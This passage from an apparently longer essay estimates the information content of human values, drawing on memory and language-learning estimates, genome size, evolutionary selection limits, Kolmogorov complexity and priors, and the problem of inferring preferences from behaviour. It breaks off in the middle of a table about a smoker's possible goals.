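The formula also includes a factor of one half that is correct if R and r are variances, but Mollica and Piantadosi define them as standard deviations, which are the square roots of variances. Their formula for a single dimension then gives log2(R / r), twice as much. Correcting this would raise the best guess for word meanings to 24 million bits and for the whole language to about 3 megabytes. A factor of two matters little in an estimate meant only to have the right order of magnitude, but "1.5 megabytes" suggests more precision than the calculation supports.

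Other simplifications could make the estimate too low or too high. Mollica and Piantadosi point out that a word's meaning may be much more precise than the distance to its nearest neighbour suggests, which would make their figure too low. They also add up the words as if each were learned separately. In Landauer and Dumais's model, most of the knowledge came from indirect inference, not from words appearing together. If children learn in a similar way, they learn something about other words from each new one, and the total counts some of the information twice.

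The flashcard estimate in *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* depends heavily on how many bits each card is assumed to hold. Someone who reviews flashcards for ten minutes a day over 80 years could permanently learn at most about 240,000 of them. The essay allows up to a kilobyte per card, which gives a limit of 240 megabytes. Mollica and Piantadosi's figures come to about 312 bits for everything an adult knows about a word. At 312 bits per card, the total would be only about 9 megabytes.

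### The space the child gets for free

The estimate of 12 million bits covers only where each word goes in the space, and assumes that the child already has all 300 dimensions. *How much information is in a language?*, an online commentary on the estimate, objects that the calculation doesn't count the storage needed for what the dimensions are or what they mean.

In a game of Twenty Questions with 300 questions, someone who has the list of questions can use 300 yes-or-no answers to work out which word the other player has in mind, but the answers are useless without the list. At Shannon's rate, 300 questions of 100 letters each come to only about 30,000 bits, but that rate assumes a reader who knows English and so already understands the questions. Landauer and Dumais's program had to extract its dimensions, which correspond to the questions in the game, from a large body of text. A child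 presumably gets something similar from a mixture of biology and experience.

For their lower bound, Mollica and Piantadosi assume the child starts with even more knowledge. Following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, they suppose that the child is born with all 40,000 meanings and only has to match them to words. The number of possible matchings is 40,000 × 39,999 × 39,998 and so on down to 1, and picking out the right one takes 553,809 bits. That is about 14 bits per word, instead of 300, for the same vocabulary.

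*How much information is in a language?* doubts that children start with all these meanings. Its author accepts that a child may have some idea of "mother", "red", "water" or "sweet" before learning the word, but argues that many other meanings can't exist until people have language to construct them. A child can hardly be born with the concept of a mortgage, for example. The objection counts against the lower bound more than the best guess, because a point in a space doesn't need a concept attached to it in advance. But the best guess still assumes that the space can represent concepts like this one.

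Mollica and Piantadosi count from what they call "a plausible space of logically possible alternatives", and acknowledge that little is known about the biases with which children begin to learn language. They also argue that a child with a short list of possible languages may not have much of an advantage over one with an unlimited list and the right biases. Their 1.5 megabytes is a conditional description length, which takes as given things such as the space of meanings, the range of sounds a human can hear, and the kinds of structure a sentence can have. They didn't try to measure how much information it would take to describe English to a reader with no human background.

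### Ten bits per second

Landauer measured how fast people learn things they can later recall or recognise. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people can turn information into action at about 10 bits per second.

In one of their examples, a fast typist copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or 10 keystrokes a second. That is about 10 bits per second at Shannon's rate of about 1 bit per letter. According to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Zheng also looked at studies of reading and of competitive video games, including Tetris.

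Slow fingers don't seem to be the explanation. The New York Times (2024) describes a calculation for blindfold Rubik's cube, in which players study the cube and then solve it blindfolded. In 2023 Tommy Cherry studied a cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible positions, so identifying one takes about 65 bits, and Cherry took in 11.8 bits per second.

These rates also depend on what the observer expects. *One Minute Every Moment* estimates the information rate of human languages at about 39 bits per second, nearly four times the typist's rate. Much of that gap could arise because the two calculations use different amounts of context to predict what comes next.

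At 10 bits per second, a person could handle at most 15 billion bits, or 1.9 gigabytes, in deliberate tasks during the 1.5 billion waking seconds in 70 years. This figure doesn't measure how much they remember, and the typist may remember almost none of the manuscript. Landauer's totals are four to thirty times lower, as one would expect if people forget most of what they process.

The figure of 1.9 gigabytes is not a limit on everything experience can do to a brain. Zheng and Meister contrast the slowness of behaviour with the senses, which handle thousands of items in parallel. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* quotes an argument from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that suggests the brain takes in more. A brain has about 10^14 synapses but lives for only about 10^9 seconds. To set that many synapses from experience, it would need about 100,000 separate constraints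 every second, and Hinton thinks only sensory input could supply so many. He concludes that the brain must do a lot of learning without anyone telling it the right answers.

Hinton's argument shows how an estimate based on typing or memory tests could miss most of what a child learns by looking around. Someone who has learned to recognise faces in bad light may have drawn on years of visual experience, and neither a typing test nor a comparison with other adults who can do the same would measure what they learned. The argument doesn't show that people acquire 100,000 useful bits a second, because genes or chance could set many of the synapses and much sensory input is repetitive.

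### From language and memory to values

Landauer measured memory, Mollica and Piantadosi measured language, and Zheng and Meister measured behaviour, but none of them measured values. Anyone who gives a figure in megabytes for human values is extrapolating from a measurement of something else, and has to explain why values should be about the same size.

Landauer's total covers only what people can recall or recognise in a test, so it may not be an upper limit on the number of bits in a person's values. The usual argument that it is one assumes that the total includes everything a person learns, values among them. But values may depend on experiences that would never show up in a test. Suppose a dog bites a two-year-old, who grows up to dislike dogs. Adults remember almost nothing from before the age of three or four, so she would score zero on any test about the bite, even though it changed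 what she cares about. The same goes for habits, tastes and sympathies that people pick up without noticing.

The 1.5-megabyte figure is an even worse estimate of everything a person learns, because it covers only language. It's about eighty times smaller than Landauer's billion bits, and a person's values could take up more information than their language without contradicting either estimate.

The true figure could also be far smaller than these totals, because most of what people remember has little to do with what they value. Landauer's billion bits include melodies, faces and the plots of films. A person could forget nearly all of this information and still make the same moral judgements.

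One could extrapolate from the words people use for values. Suppose English has a thousand of them, such as "cruel", "fair" and "loyal". At 300 bits each, learning their meanings would take 300,000 bits, or less than 40 kilobytes. But those bits only place each word in a space of meanings the learner already has. They don't specify how much cruelty matters compared with loyalty, and two people can agree on what "loyal" means but disagree about whether to report a friend to the police.

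Another way is to count the signals a child gets from other people. If adults showed approval or disapproval 100 times a day for 18 years, the child would receive at most 657,000 bits, or 82 kilobytes, at one bit each. The real number would be lower if the child could partly predict the reactions, and higher if it included stories, arguments and watching how other people behave. The calculation also depends on how the child interprets each signal. A child who gets told off for hitting her brother has to work out whether the rule is about hitting, brothers, or getting caught. If she settles on the right rule after one telling-off, her choice depended mostly on whatever already made her favour that rule.

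*How Complex Are Individual Differences?* comes closer to a figure for values, because it is about how many bits it would take to turn an average human brain into a particular person's. It doesn't give a total, but it lists the sizes of various records that might help. Intelligence and personality test results take 1 to 100 bits, an autobiography less than a megabyte, and a lifetime's writings less than 10 gigabytes. According to the essay, a few test scores can predict a surprising amount about a person but are nowhere near enough to reproduce that person. These figures are the sizes of records, which may omit some of what a person values. They are also additions to a complete average brain; 100 bits of personality test results can be useful because the reader already knows what people are like.

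## What do shared biology and development supply that the learned part leaves out?

Every estimate of what people learn leaves out what the learner already had at the start. Landauer's volunteers could see and read before he tested them, and the child in Mollica and Piantadosi's calculation already has a space of possible meanings. Some of this comes from earlier experience, but a child also needs something to start learning with, and people inherit most of that as DNA. The size of a genome is easy to measure, so several writers have used it to set an upper limit on how much information the human-like prior could contain.

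### How much fits in a genome

DNA is a chain of units called bases. There are four kinds, so each base can store 2 bits. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion bases, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The total changes with what one counts, as Dynomight, in *How Much Information is in DNA?*, shows:

| What the figure counts | Size |
|---|---|
| Both copies of a woman's genome, one from each parent | 1.51 gigabytes |
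| One copy | 775 megabytes |
| Both copies, after the best available compression | about 575 megabytes |
| The shortest DNA that would still produce the same person | 30 to 375 megabytes |
| One person's differences from a reference genome | under 15 megabytes |

The fourth row is a guess about how much DNA one could delete or rearrange without changing the person who grows from it. Dynomight gives 60 to 750 megabytes, but the calculation counts the 2 bits per base twice, so the range should be half that, 30 to 375 megabytes.

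The last figure is so small because it assumes a reader who already has the reference genome. Any two people's DNA is about 99.6% identical, and the reference supplies whatever they share. The figure is therefore a poor measure of a human-like prior, which consists of what people share. Dynomight similarly prefers the larger figures because the most important DNA tends to vary least from person to person.

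Even the larger figures overestimate the prior, because they cover the DNA for the whole body, including the kidneys, kneecaps and immune system.

### The 25-megabyte limit

*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues that most human DNA can't be useful. Mammals make about one copying error per 100 million bases in each generation. If a genome had 100 million bases that mattered, each child would get about one new harmful error, and selection would have to remove these errors as fast as they arose. Yudkowsky reasoned that each error leads to one death on average, however mild it is. An error that raises the risk of dying by only 0.01% will spread to about 10,000 people before it kills one of them.

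According to Yudkowsky, a mammal species can survive losing at most about half of its offspring in each generation. He called this 1 bit of selection because it eliminates half the possibilities. On these assumptions, selection can protect about 100 million bases against copying errors, which is 25 megabytes at 2 bits per base.

Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check this, but it didn't give the result he expected. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a population could maintain grew with the inverse square of the error rate, which might allow the entire genome to be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a note to the essay advising readers not to cite his calculation. The LessWrong Wiki points out that the real amount could still be below 25 megabytes, since the failure of an argument for a limit doesn't show that the real amount exceeds it.

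The weak step is the assumption of "one mutation, one death". Dynomight describes two parents who each carry ten harmful mutations in different places. Some of their children might inherit 13 and others only seven. If the children with 13 are less likely to reproduce, a single death can remove several mutations at once.

Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020) conclude in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* that harmful mutations probably don't put a low limit on how much of the genome can be functional. A related argument for such a limit compares the average person with an imaginary person who has no harmful mutations. If a quarter of the genome were functional, that person would have to be about 3,000 times as fit as the average, which seems absurd. But they calculate that nobody like this would ever be born. If each mutation reduces fitness by 1%, the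 fittest person likely to appear in a population of a billion would be only 2.7 times as fit as the average.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) explain in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* how a genome could hold so much information with so little selection. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different DNA sequences. A base contributes 2 bits if selection completely determines it, and less if selection only makes one version somewhat more common. In one of their simulations, selection acted weakly on 1,000 sites with two possible versions each. Each site held about 0.09 bits, for a total of 88 bits, and maintaining this total took about 0.001 bits of selection per generation.

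In Hledík and colleagues' model, one bit of selection can maintain at most a number of bits roughly equal to the population size divided by the error rate. For a population of 10,000 and an error rate of one in 100 million, that is 10^12 bits, far more than the genome can hold. They don't claim that real genomes hold anywhere near this much, because some selection is strong and therefore less efficient, and genes can interfere with each other. They also note that an earlier researcher had derived the inverse-square relationship for very large populations.

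Researchers also disagree about how fast evolution adds information. The geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated the information gained when one type of organism takes over a population as log2(1/p), where p is the share it started with, so the takeover of a type that began as one in 1,024 would add 10 bits. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that if only two types are possible, the outcome settles one yes-or-no question and can't add more than 1 bit. The physicist David MacKay calculated that sexual populations can gain information much faster than 1 bit per generation. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit of about 1 bit and calls MacKay's assumption about how genes combine to affect fitness absurd. Hledík and colleagues agree that faster rates are possible in principle, but only when selection on each gene is weak.

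### What the selected bits would describe

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected, in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, that even a correct limit on selection might not limit the length of a description. If a programmer starts with code produced by random changes and mindless copying, and may correct only 1,000 bits of it, far more than 1,000 bits of the finished program could be useful. The 1,000 corrections also wouldn't be enough to reconstruct the program, because it depends on the random changes too.

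Yudkowsky replied that his limit applied to the number of bases that matter, wherever they came from, because copying errors affect all of them. That answers a question about biology, but estimating the length of a description requires subtracting any repetition among those bases and including the lucky accidents that selection preserved.

Biologists can also estimate the useful share of the genome directly, by looking for places where harmful mutations have tended to disappear. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* gives a range of 7.1% to 9.2%. At 2 bits per base, 8.2% is about 64 megabytes. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* reports a similar share, 9.0% to 9.2%, for DNA that doesn't code for proteins. The ENCODE project got 80% by counting any region with certain kinds of biochemical activity, but much of that activity may make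 no difference to the organism.

The 64-megabyte estimate could be too high, because many bases could change without any effect. For example, three bases of protein-coding DNA can store 6 bits, but they only have to specify one of 20 amino acids or a stop signal, which takes 4.4 bits. The estimate could also be too low, because selection too weak for these methods to detect might have slightly shaped much of the remaining DNA.

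### Small generators, large values

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values can be complex even if everything people inherit fits into a few hundred megabytes or less, because human values are different from their generators. The generators, which include inborn drives and the rules by which a brain learns, turn data from the world into values. Similarly, the code that trains a language model may fit in a few files, while the finished model fills many gigabytes with information extracted from its training data.

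In a comment under *The heritability of human values*, Byrnes guesses that describing everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions of lines of pseudocode, while describing the inborn drives would take thousands. At forty characters a line, the description of the adult's desires would take up 40 megabytes to 40 gigabytes or more. Byrnes supports the contrast by comparing 25,000 genes with 100 trillion synapses. But the number of synapses bears on how much a brain could store, not on the size of its values.

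The relationship between the two sizes is simple to write down. If g is the generators, e is a person's experience and v is the resulting values, then

K(v) ≤ K(g) + K(e) + a small overhead

because anyone who has g and e can run one on the other to get v. A small K(g) therefore doesn't guarantee a small K(v), as the commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* objected about inborn drives.

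The essay itself is more optimistic. It argues that evolution had to control motivation through a few narrow channels, so that small genetic changes could alter behaviour. It estimates that an AI system learning from human behaviour would need about 200 times fewer examples if our rewards depended on 10 features instead of 1,000. But the calculation assumes that the system already has the features, so if one of them is "this person is my friend", somebody still has to supply the concept of a friend.

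The inequality gives only an upper limit, so a large amount of experience doesn't prove that values take many bits to specify. Most of what happens to a child probably makes no lasting difference to what they care about. People who grew up in different villages with different neighbours can still share many values.

Wentworth sees a practical use for the distinction. If researchers could work out the generators, they could give an AI system data like that which people grow up with, and it should arrive at human values, within the range found among people raised in similar surroundings. The commenter who pointed to the gap between Stone Age and modern values thinks that genes are far too narrow a set of generators for this. AI systems already have access to human genomes and to plenty of information about people of all ages. Even if someone told a system which genes matter, it would still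 have to know how to raise a virtual child and which differences between childhoods affect the adult's values.

Culture may have to count as a generator too. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) argues that human values are mainly concepts that people learn through language, and that lower-level reward signals tie these concepts to behaviour. If so, a description of the generators would have to include much of a culture as well as a genome. Leaving culture out keeps the generators small, but culture then becomes part of the experience and adds to K(e) instead.

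### Pointing at a concept that doesn't exist yet

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that it is hard for evolution to build in values such as a fear of death directly. A child forms the concept of death over several years, and the brain cells that represent it probably won't be in a predictable place. A gene can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death if nothing in the genome indicates where those thoughts will occur. Similarly, if a neural network hasn't yet learned what a tree is, a programmer can't write code to read off its estimate of how many trees there are, even if it is bound to learn the concept eventually.

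Genes can target the senses more easily, because sensory nerve cells are in predictable places. Turner accepts that genes could specify a crude detector for cute faces, connect it to cells from the eye, and have it trigger a reward. He thinks they can't do the same for thoughts about family, cheating or social status. He also points out that people blind since birth care about other people, even though their brains organise many functions differently. A circuit wired to a fixed place would often miss the concept of a person in their brains.

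If Turner is right, a complete list of inborn drives would contain simple signals and learning rules, but not most of what people recognise as values. The fear of death, for example, would appear only after a child had learned what death is.

Critics reply that genes don't need to specify the location in advance. They could encode a few crude examples of, say, a tree, and a process that finds the cells that respond most strongly to them. Turner originally put the chance that evolution had produced any such workaround for thoughts about other people below 4%. By October 2024 he had raised his estimate for this kind of genetic access to 30%, after researchers found a way to make a neural network store certain kinds of learning in chosen regions.

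An article in Asterisk, an online magazine, describes a more detailed proposal by Byrnes. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, produces inborn reactions. For example, a baby laughs when there are mild signs of danger but it is basically safe, as when a parent tickles it. Elsewhere in the brain, circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors learn to predict these reactions. The one that predicts laughter starts with inputs from many cells in the parts of the brain that learn about the world. It strengthens the inputs that improve its predictions and weakens the others. In this account, that learning is why the person can laugh years later at a joke, even though genes could not have described the joke.

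There may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits, each for a different reaction. The article cites some supporting evidence, including a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the regions that would do the steering. But it says the theory is far from validated in its details.

Byrnes's proposal would explain how a few inborn signals can become attached to sophisticated concepts, but listing the signals wouldn't convey those concepts. A description of the laughter circuit helps to specify someone's sense of humour only if the reader can also learn concepts such as embarrassment and irony.

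### What it takes to unpack a genome

Writing out the wiring of the human cortex connection by connection would take at least 10^15 bits, according to *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). The genome has only billions of bits, too few to list every connection, so it contains rules for growing the wiring. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size in a few words.

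Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much ability such rules could carry. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, and it got 98% right. They also trained a second network, with only about 2,000 weights, to serve as a genome. It took the labels of any two units in the large network and produced the strength of the connection between them. Training alternated between the two networks. The large one practised on digits, the small one learned to approximate its weights, and the approximation became the large network's next starting point. In the end, a large network built entirely from the small one recognised 94% of digits before any training of its own. With compression of about 1,000 to 1, it still recognised 79%.

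The abilities the digit network inherited were specific. When Shuvaev and colleagues gave it pictures of clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than a network that started from random weights. A more complex network built for photographs did better, and its first two layers helped it learn to read house numbers. A compact prior can save a learner a lot of work on problems it suits but slow learning on others.

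The 2,000 weights also aren't a full description of the large network. Rebuilding that network also requires the list of units and their labels, the layout of the layers, and a program that queries the small network for every pair. A human genome similarly needs a living cell, a womb and a world to grow up in. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* argues that "encoding" is only a metaphor here, because even a gene for a protein reliably produces that protein only under normal conditions. A human egg given a lizard's DNA presumably wouldn't grow into a lizard.

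The surroundings can also replace information in the genome. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) describes how the genome can shrink when development starts to rely on an external cue instead of an internal one. For instance, if every child in a species' history has seen solid objects fall, genes that prepare the brain to learn about falling may be enough. A reader who had the genome but had never experienced gravity would lack information that every human child gets from its surroundings.

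How much all this matters depends on how much computing the reader can do. One way to make the limit explicit is to count only programs that finish in time:

K^t(x|y) = the length of the shortest program that prints x from y within t steps

Reducing t can make this length grow but never shrink, because it rules out programs and adds none.

With unlimited computing power, a reader given the genome and enough detail to set up its surroundings could simulate a whole childhood and question the adult. The length of that description in bits is therefore an upper limit on the number needed to specify a typical person's values. Like Arbital's 100-state machine, the simulation is far beyond what anyone could run.

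With realistic computing power, the reader needs much of the result of development in usable form. It could be given the developed brain, or another system that makes the same judgements. Alternatively, it could be given the learning rules and then the experience, which may take up far more data than the genome. Dynomight compares the 1.5 gigabytes of a person's DNA to about 40 minutes of standard-definition video. At that rate, recording everything a child sees in 18 years, for 16 waking hours a day, would take nearly 240 terabytes.

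Most of that recording would be repetitive, and a learner might need only a small part of it. But it would leave out touch, hunger, and the way a child's own actions change what happens next. Replacing a childhood could therefore take much less or much more than 240 terabytes of data, and the genome's size doesn't help to estimate how much.

### How little separates one person from another

A reader who already has everything people share may need very little more information to pick out one person. In the extreme case, the reader has a numbered list of all 8 billion people alive that fully describes each person's values, and 33 bits are enough to identify anyone's values. Gwern Branwen's *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* considers a less extreme case, in which the reader starts with an average human brain.

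According to Branwen, a person's genome differs from a reference genome by perhaps 5 million small mutations and 2,500 larger changes. One method of recording these differences takes about 125 megabytes, but better encoding might reduce that to a few megabytes. The results of a standard test of half a million common variants fit in less than one megabyte.

Across thousands of traits in twin studies, genetic differences account for about half of the variation between people on average, and a shared family environment for about 17%. These studies compare people with each other, so they leave out whatever everyone inherits, and their results don't mean that genes supply half of anyone's values. Genetic differences have almost nothing to do with whether someone speaks English or Japanese, yet nobody could learn either without a human brain. Genes can also influence a trait without encoding the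 trait itself. Mathematical ability runs in families, but algebra is unlikely to be innate, and the genes involved may affect learning more generally.

Psychological test scores take even fewer bits. Branwen allows about 10 bits for a full intelligence test, including its separate scores for abilities such as vocabulary. An IQ score takes about 6 bits if recorded to the nearest point and about 2 if recorded to the nearest 15 points. A few such scores are useful because human traits tend to be correlated. According to studies Branwen cites, Facebook posts can predict 13% of the variation in measured IQ and 9% to 17% of the variation in the main personality traits.

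Branwen suggests keeping a diary to get a fuller picture of a person. Writing for 10 minutes a day over 60 years would take nearly 4,000 hours and produce less than 2 megabytes. The diary would leave out most of what happened to the person, but Branwen argues that much of it doesn't matter. If childhood abuse has left someone unable to form relationships, that will show up in their later life, so a reconstruction can include it without any memory of the abuse. A reconstruction also doesn't need to reproduce the random variation in how someone answers the same question on different days.

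Branwen concludes that people's brains are more alike than different, and that recreating someone from the records they leave behind may be more feasible than most people assume. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a short value specification. A description of someone's values could leave out the history that produced them and most of the person's skills and memories.

A diary might still miss values that never came up. Someone who has never had to choose between their job and a friend's safety may have written nothing that shows what they would do. A good model of people in general could fill some of these gaps with likely answers. But when the person is unusual, the likely answer will be wrong, and correcting it takes more bits.

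These figures are the smallest because they rely most on what the reader supplies. A 2-megabyte diary is one four-billionth of the 8,000 terabytes needed to record every cell and connection in a brain. A reader could probably interpret the diary with far less than a complete brain, but it would need some way to work out what a sentence like "I couldn't face my sister" implies about its writer.

The length of the description also depends on which brain the reader has. There is no neutral average, since an average of English and Japanese speakers might speak neither language. A description of an English speaker can leave out the language if the reader speaks English, but for a reader who speaks only Japanese it needs roughly another 1.5 megabytes by Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate, perhaps less if knowing one language helps with another. The same applies to values. A reader who grew up in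 the same town already knows what people there consider rude, generous or unforgivable, while a reader from elsewhere would have to learn it from the diary.

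## Is a small learned part still small for a mind with a different prior?

A diary can be short because human readers use their own experience of hunger, embarrassment and family life to fill in most of what the writer leaves out. A learner with a different prior needs extra bits to reach the same conclusions, and the number depends on how far its prior is from the human one.

### The price of a different guess

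With the best code for their prior, people need log2(1/p) bits to pick out a hypothesis to which they give probability p. Another learner that gives the same hypothesis probability q needs log2(1/q) bits. The difference is:

extra bits = log2(1/q) − log2(1/p) = log2(p/q)

If people give the right answer a one in four chance and a learner with a different prior gives it one in 64, that learner needs 4 more bits than people do. A teacher can supply them as a longer message or as more evidence, such as four more yes-no answers that each rule out half of the remaining possibilities.

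Take the girl who gets told off for hitting her brother. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Rule she might infer | People's probability | Other learner's probability | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't hit people | 1/2 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Don't hit your brother | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Don't get caught | 1/8 | 1/4 | −1 |
| Don't hit people before lunch | 1/8 | 1/2 | −2 |

The other learner needs 2 extra bits to arrive at "don't hit people". If the adults had really meant the odd rule about lunch, it would have needed 2 bits fewer than a child. To get the average, multiply each difference by the probability people give that rule, and add up the results:

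D(p‖q) = Σ p × log2(p/q) = 1 + 0.25 − 0.125 − 0.25 = 0.875 bits

This average is called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero if the two priors are the same and positive if they differ, so a different prior can need fewer bits in a single case but not on average. Weighting by people's probabilities assumes that the right answers occur about as often as people expect. That is reasonable for human values, because the adults who make the rules have much the same prior as the children who learn them.

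The divergence has no upper limit. If a learner gives the right hypothesis a probability of zero, no amount of evidence will raise that probability.

### A constant that theorists can usually ignore

The choice of programming language can also act as a prior. Solomonoff proposed a prior in which a hypothesis becomes half as likely with each bit added to its shortest program, so a hypothesis whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a probability of about one in a million. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents this as a formal version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. But the length of the shortest program depends on the language, so each language gives a different prior.

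The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. If U and V are two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant c such that, for every object x:

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

To prove it, we put an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of the shortest program for x in V. The result is a program in U that prints x and is longer than the original only by the length of the interpreter. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, read the constant as the length of a program that interprets one language in another. The same interpreter works for every x, so a user of U needs to include it only once.

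Theorists usually ignore the constant. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) acknowledges that it may be large but calls it irrelevant for long enough strings. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in the field treat the choice of language as largely insignificant because they prove only theorems that hold for every choice. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote Kolmogorov, who expected in 1965 that estimates from different reasonable languages would differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". He thought this would make the complexity of *War and Peace* practically unique. The novel has roughly three million characters, each worth about one bit at Shannon's rate, so a few hundred bits would change the total by about 0.01%.

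For human values, the constant is the whole question. A person's values are a single object of fixed size, so it doesn't help that the constant would become negligible for longer and longer strings. The interpreter is also very different from a translator between two languages that people designed for similar purposes. It has to describe the prior with which people learn, in a form that the other learner can use. If v is a person's values, h the human starting point and a whatever an AI system starts with, then:

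K(v|a) ≤ K(h|a) + K(v|h) + a small overhead

Estimates of what people learn concern K(v|h), the bits needed to specify a person's values for a reader who already has the human prior. The theorem sets no limit on K(h|a), the bits needed to specify the human prior for the AI system. If K(v|h) is a megabyte and K(h|a) is a gigabyte, halving the estimate of what people learn barely changes the total.

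Nobody has found an agreed way to choose a neutral language that would avoid the problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers allowing only languages that have a short interpreter in some reference language, but objects that someone then has to choose the reference language.

### Paying per concept or paying once

As an invented example, suppose that people need 10 bits to learn each concept their values depend on, and another learner needs 60. Before learning, people give the right meaning a probability of one in 1,024, while the other learner gives it about one in a billion billion. The other learner needs 50 more bits per concept, or 5 million more bits (about 0.6 megabytes) for 100,000 concepts.

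The other learner could instead start with a description of the human prior and then learn each concept at the human price. Suppose that the description takes 25 megabytes, or 200 million bits. This is the same as the limit on useful DNA that Yudkowsky withdrew, but here it is only a convenient round number. Describing the prior is cheaper if it saves more than it costs, which happens above 200 million / 50 = 4 million concepts:

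| Number of concepts | People | Other learner, concept by concept | Other learner, with the human prior described first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.125 MB | 0.75 MB | 25.125 MB |
| 4 million | 5 MB | 30 MB | 30 MB |
| 40 million | 50 MB | 300 MB | 75 MB |

With 100,000 concepts, the other learner needs six times as many bits as people do, but the total is still under a megabyte. So even a very different prior doesn't necessarily make a small learned part large. That conclusion assumes a gap of 50 bits per concept, and nobody has measured the real gap. If it were 5,000 bits, describing the human prior would take fewer bits than making up the difference for each concept once there were more than 40,000 concepts, roughly the number of words an adult knows.

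The example also treats every concept as a separate problem. A learner that knows nothing about pain would probably have trouble with "cruel", "comfort", "rescue" and "mercy" for the same reason. If describing pain took 100,000 bits and saved 20 bits on each of 10,000 concepts, the net saving would be 100,000 bits. A teacher could describe only the most useful parts of the human prior and leave out, say, how babies learn to walk. A learner that notices what its first thousand human concepts have in common should also need fewer bits for the next thousand, even if nobody describes the prior to it.

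The 25 megabytes also has to be in a form the learner can use. The useful part of a genome might be that short, but a learner without enormous computing power can't derive a judgement about cruelty from it. A usable description of the human prior could be much longer than 25 megabytes.

### When evidence makes up for a bad prior

Learners with different priors often end up agreeing once they have seen enough. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives a mathematical version of this for a predictor that uses Solomonoff's prior. If μ is the process that produces the data and x is the data so far, the expected total of the predictor's future errors, on a standard measure of error, is at most:

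(K(μ|x) + K(n)) × ln 2 + a constant

Here n is the number of observations so far, and K(n) is usually tiny. The main term, K(μ|x), is the length of the shortest description of the process for a reader who already has the data. Suppose the process repeatedly shows the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. Before the predictor has seen anything, the limit on its errors is proportional to a million. After it has seen the picture once, K(μ|x) is close to zero.

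A learner that has seen a lot of human behaviour could benefit in the same way, because a specification can leave out whatever the learner can already infer about people from the data. But this works only if the future resembles the past. If the process is about to change completely, K(μ|x) can be almost as large as it was before the learner saw any data.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and someone has observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The green hypothesis seems simpler only in a language with a basic word for "green", and the grue hypothesis can have the shorter program in a language that has a basic word for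 "grue" instead.

Evidence changes the relative probability of two hypotheses only if they predict different things. A learner that starts out thinking "grue" is a million times as likely as "green" will still think so after a million green emeralds. Something similar could happen with values, because "cruelty is wrong" and "cruelty is wrong in every kind of situation people have faced so far" agree on every past case. A learner that prefers the narrower rule would discover its mistake only in a new kind of situation, perhaps after acting on that rule.

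The usual reply is that all Solomonoff priors agree in the long run, because enough data outweighs their initial differences. Neth objects that no computer can calculate a Solomonoff prior exactly, and that the approximations a computer can calculate don't always come to agree. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to real learners. They might still come to agree, but someone would have to show it for the learners in question.

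A system that acts has even less of a guarantee. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a prior of this kind to choose the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Changing the language adds only a fixed number of errors to prediction, but no such result holds for AIXI, whose bias can last forever because it doesn't explore enough to correct it. For example, an agent convinced that a door leads to disaster will never open it, so it will never find out that the room behind it is harmless.

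### Telling goals from mistakes

Even unlimited data about what people do might not reveal what they value, because people make mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, analyse the problem by splitting a person into two parts. The reward function R scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all of the person's biases, habits and lapses of attention. The person's behaviour π is what the planner produces from the reward function:

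π = p(R)

They assume that an AI system already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, and ask whether it can work out p and R from that. Without further assumptions it can't, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The system therefore can't rule out that pursuing its best guess at R would be at least half as bad, by the person's real goals, as the worst thing it could do.

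Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this isn't enough here. Suppose a man says he wants to give up smoking, then buys a packet of cigarettes. These five explanations all predict exactly the same behaviour:

| What he wants | How he acts on it |
|---|---|
| Mainly to be healthy | He gives in to cravings |
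| Nothing at all | He follows fixed habits, whatever his goals |
| To do exactly what he does | He always does what he wants most at that moment |
| To avoid doing exactly what he does | He always does what he wants least at that moment |
| The opposite of being healthy | He acts as if his goals were reversed, and gives in to cravings |

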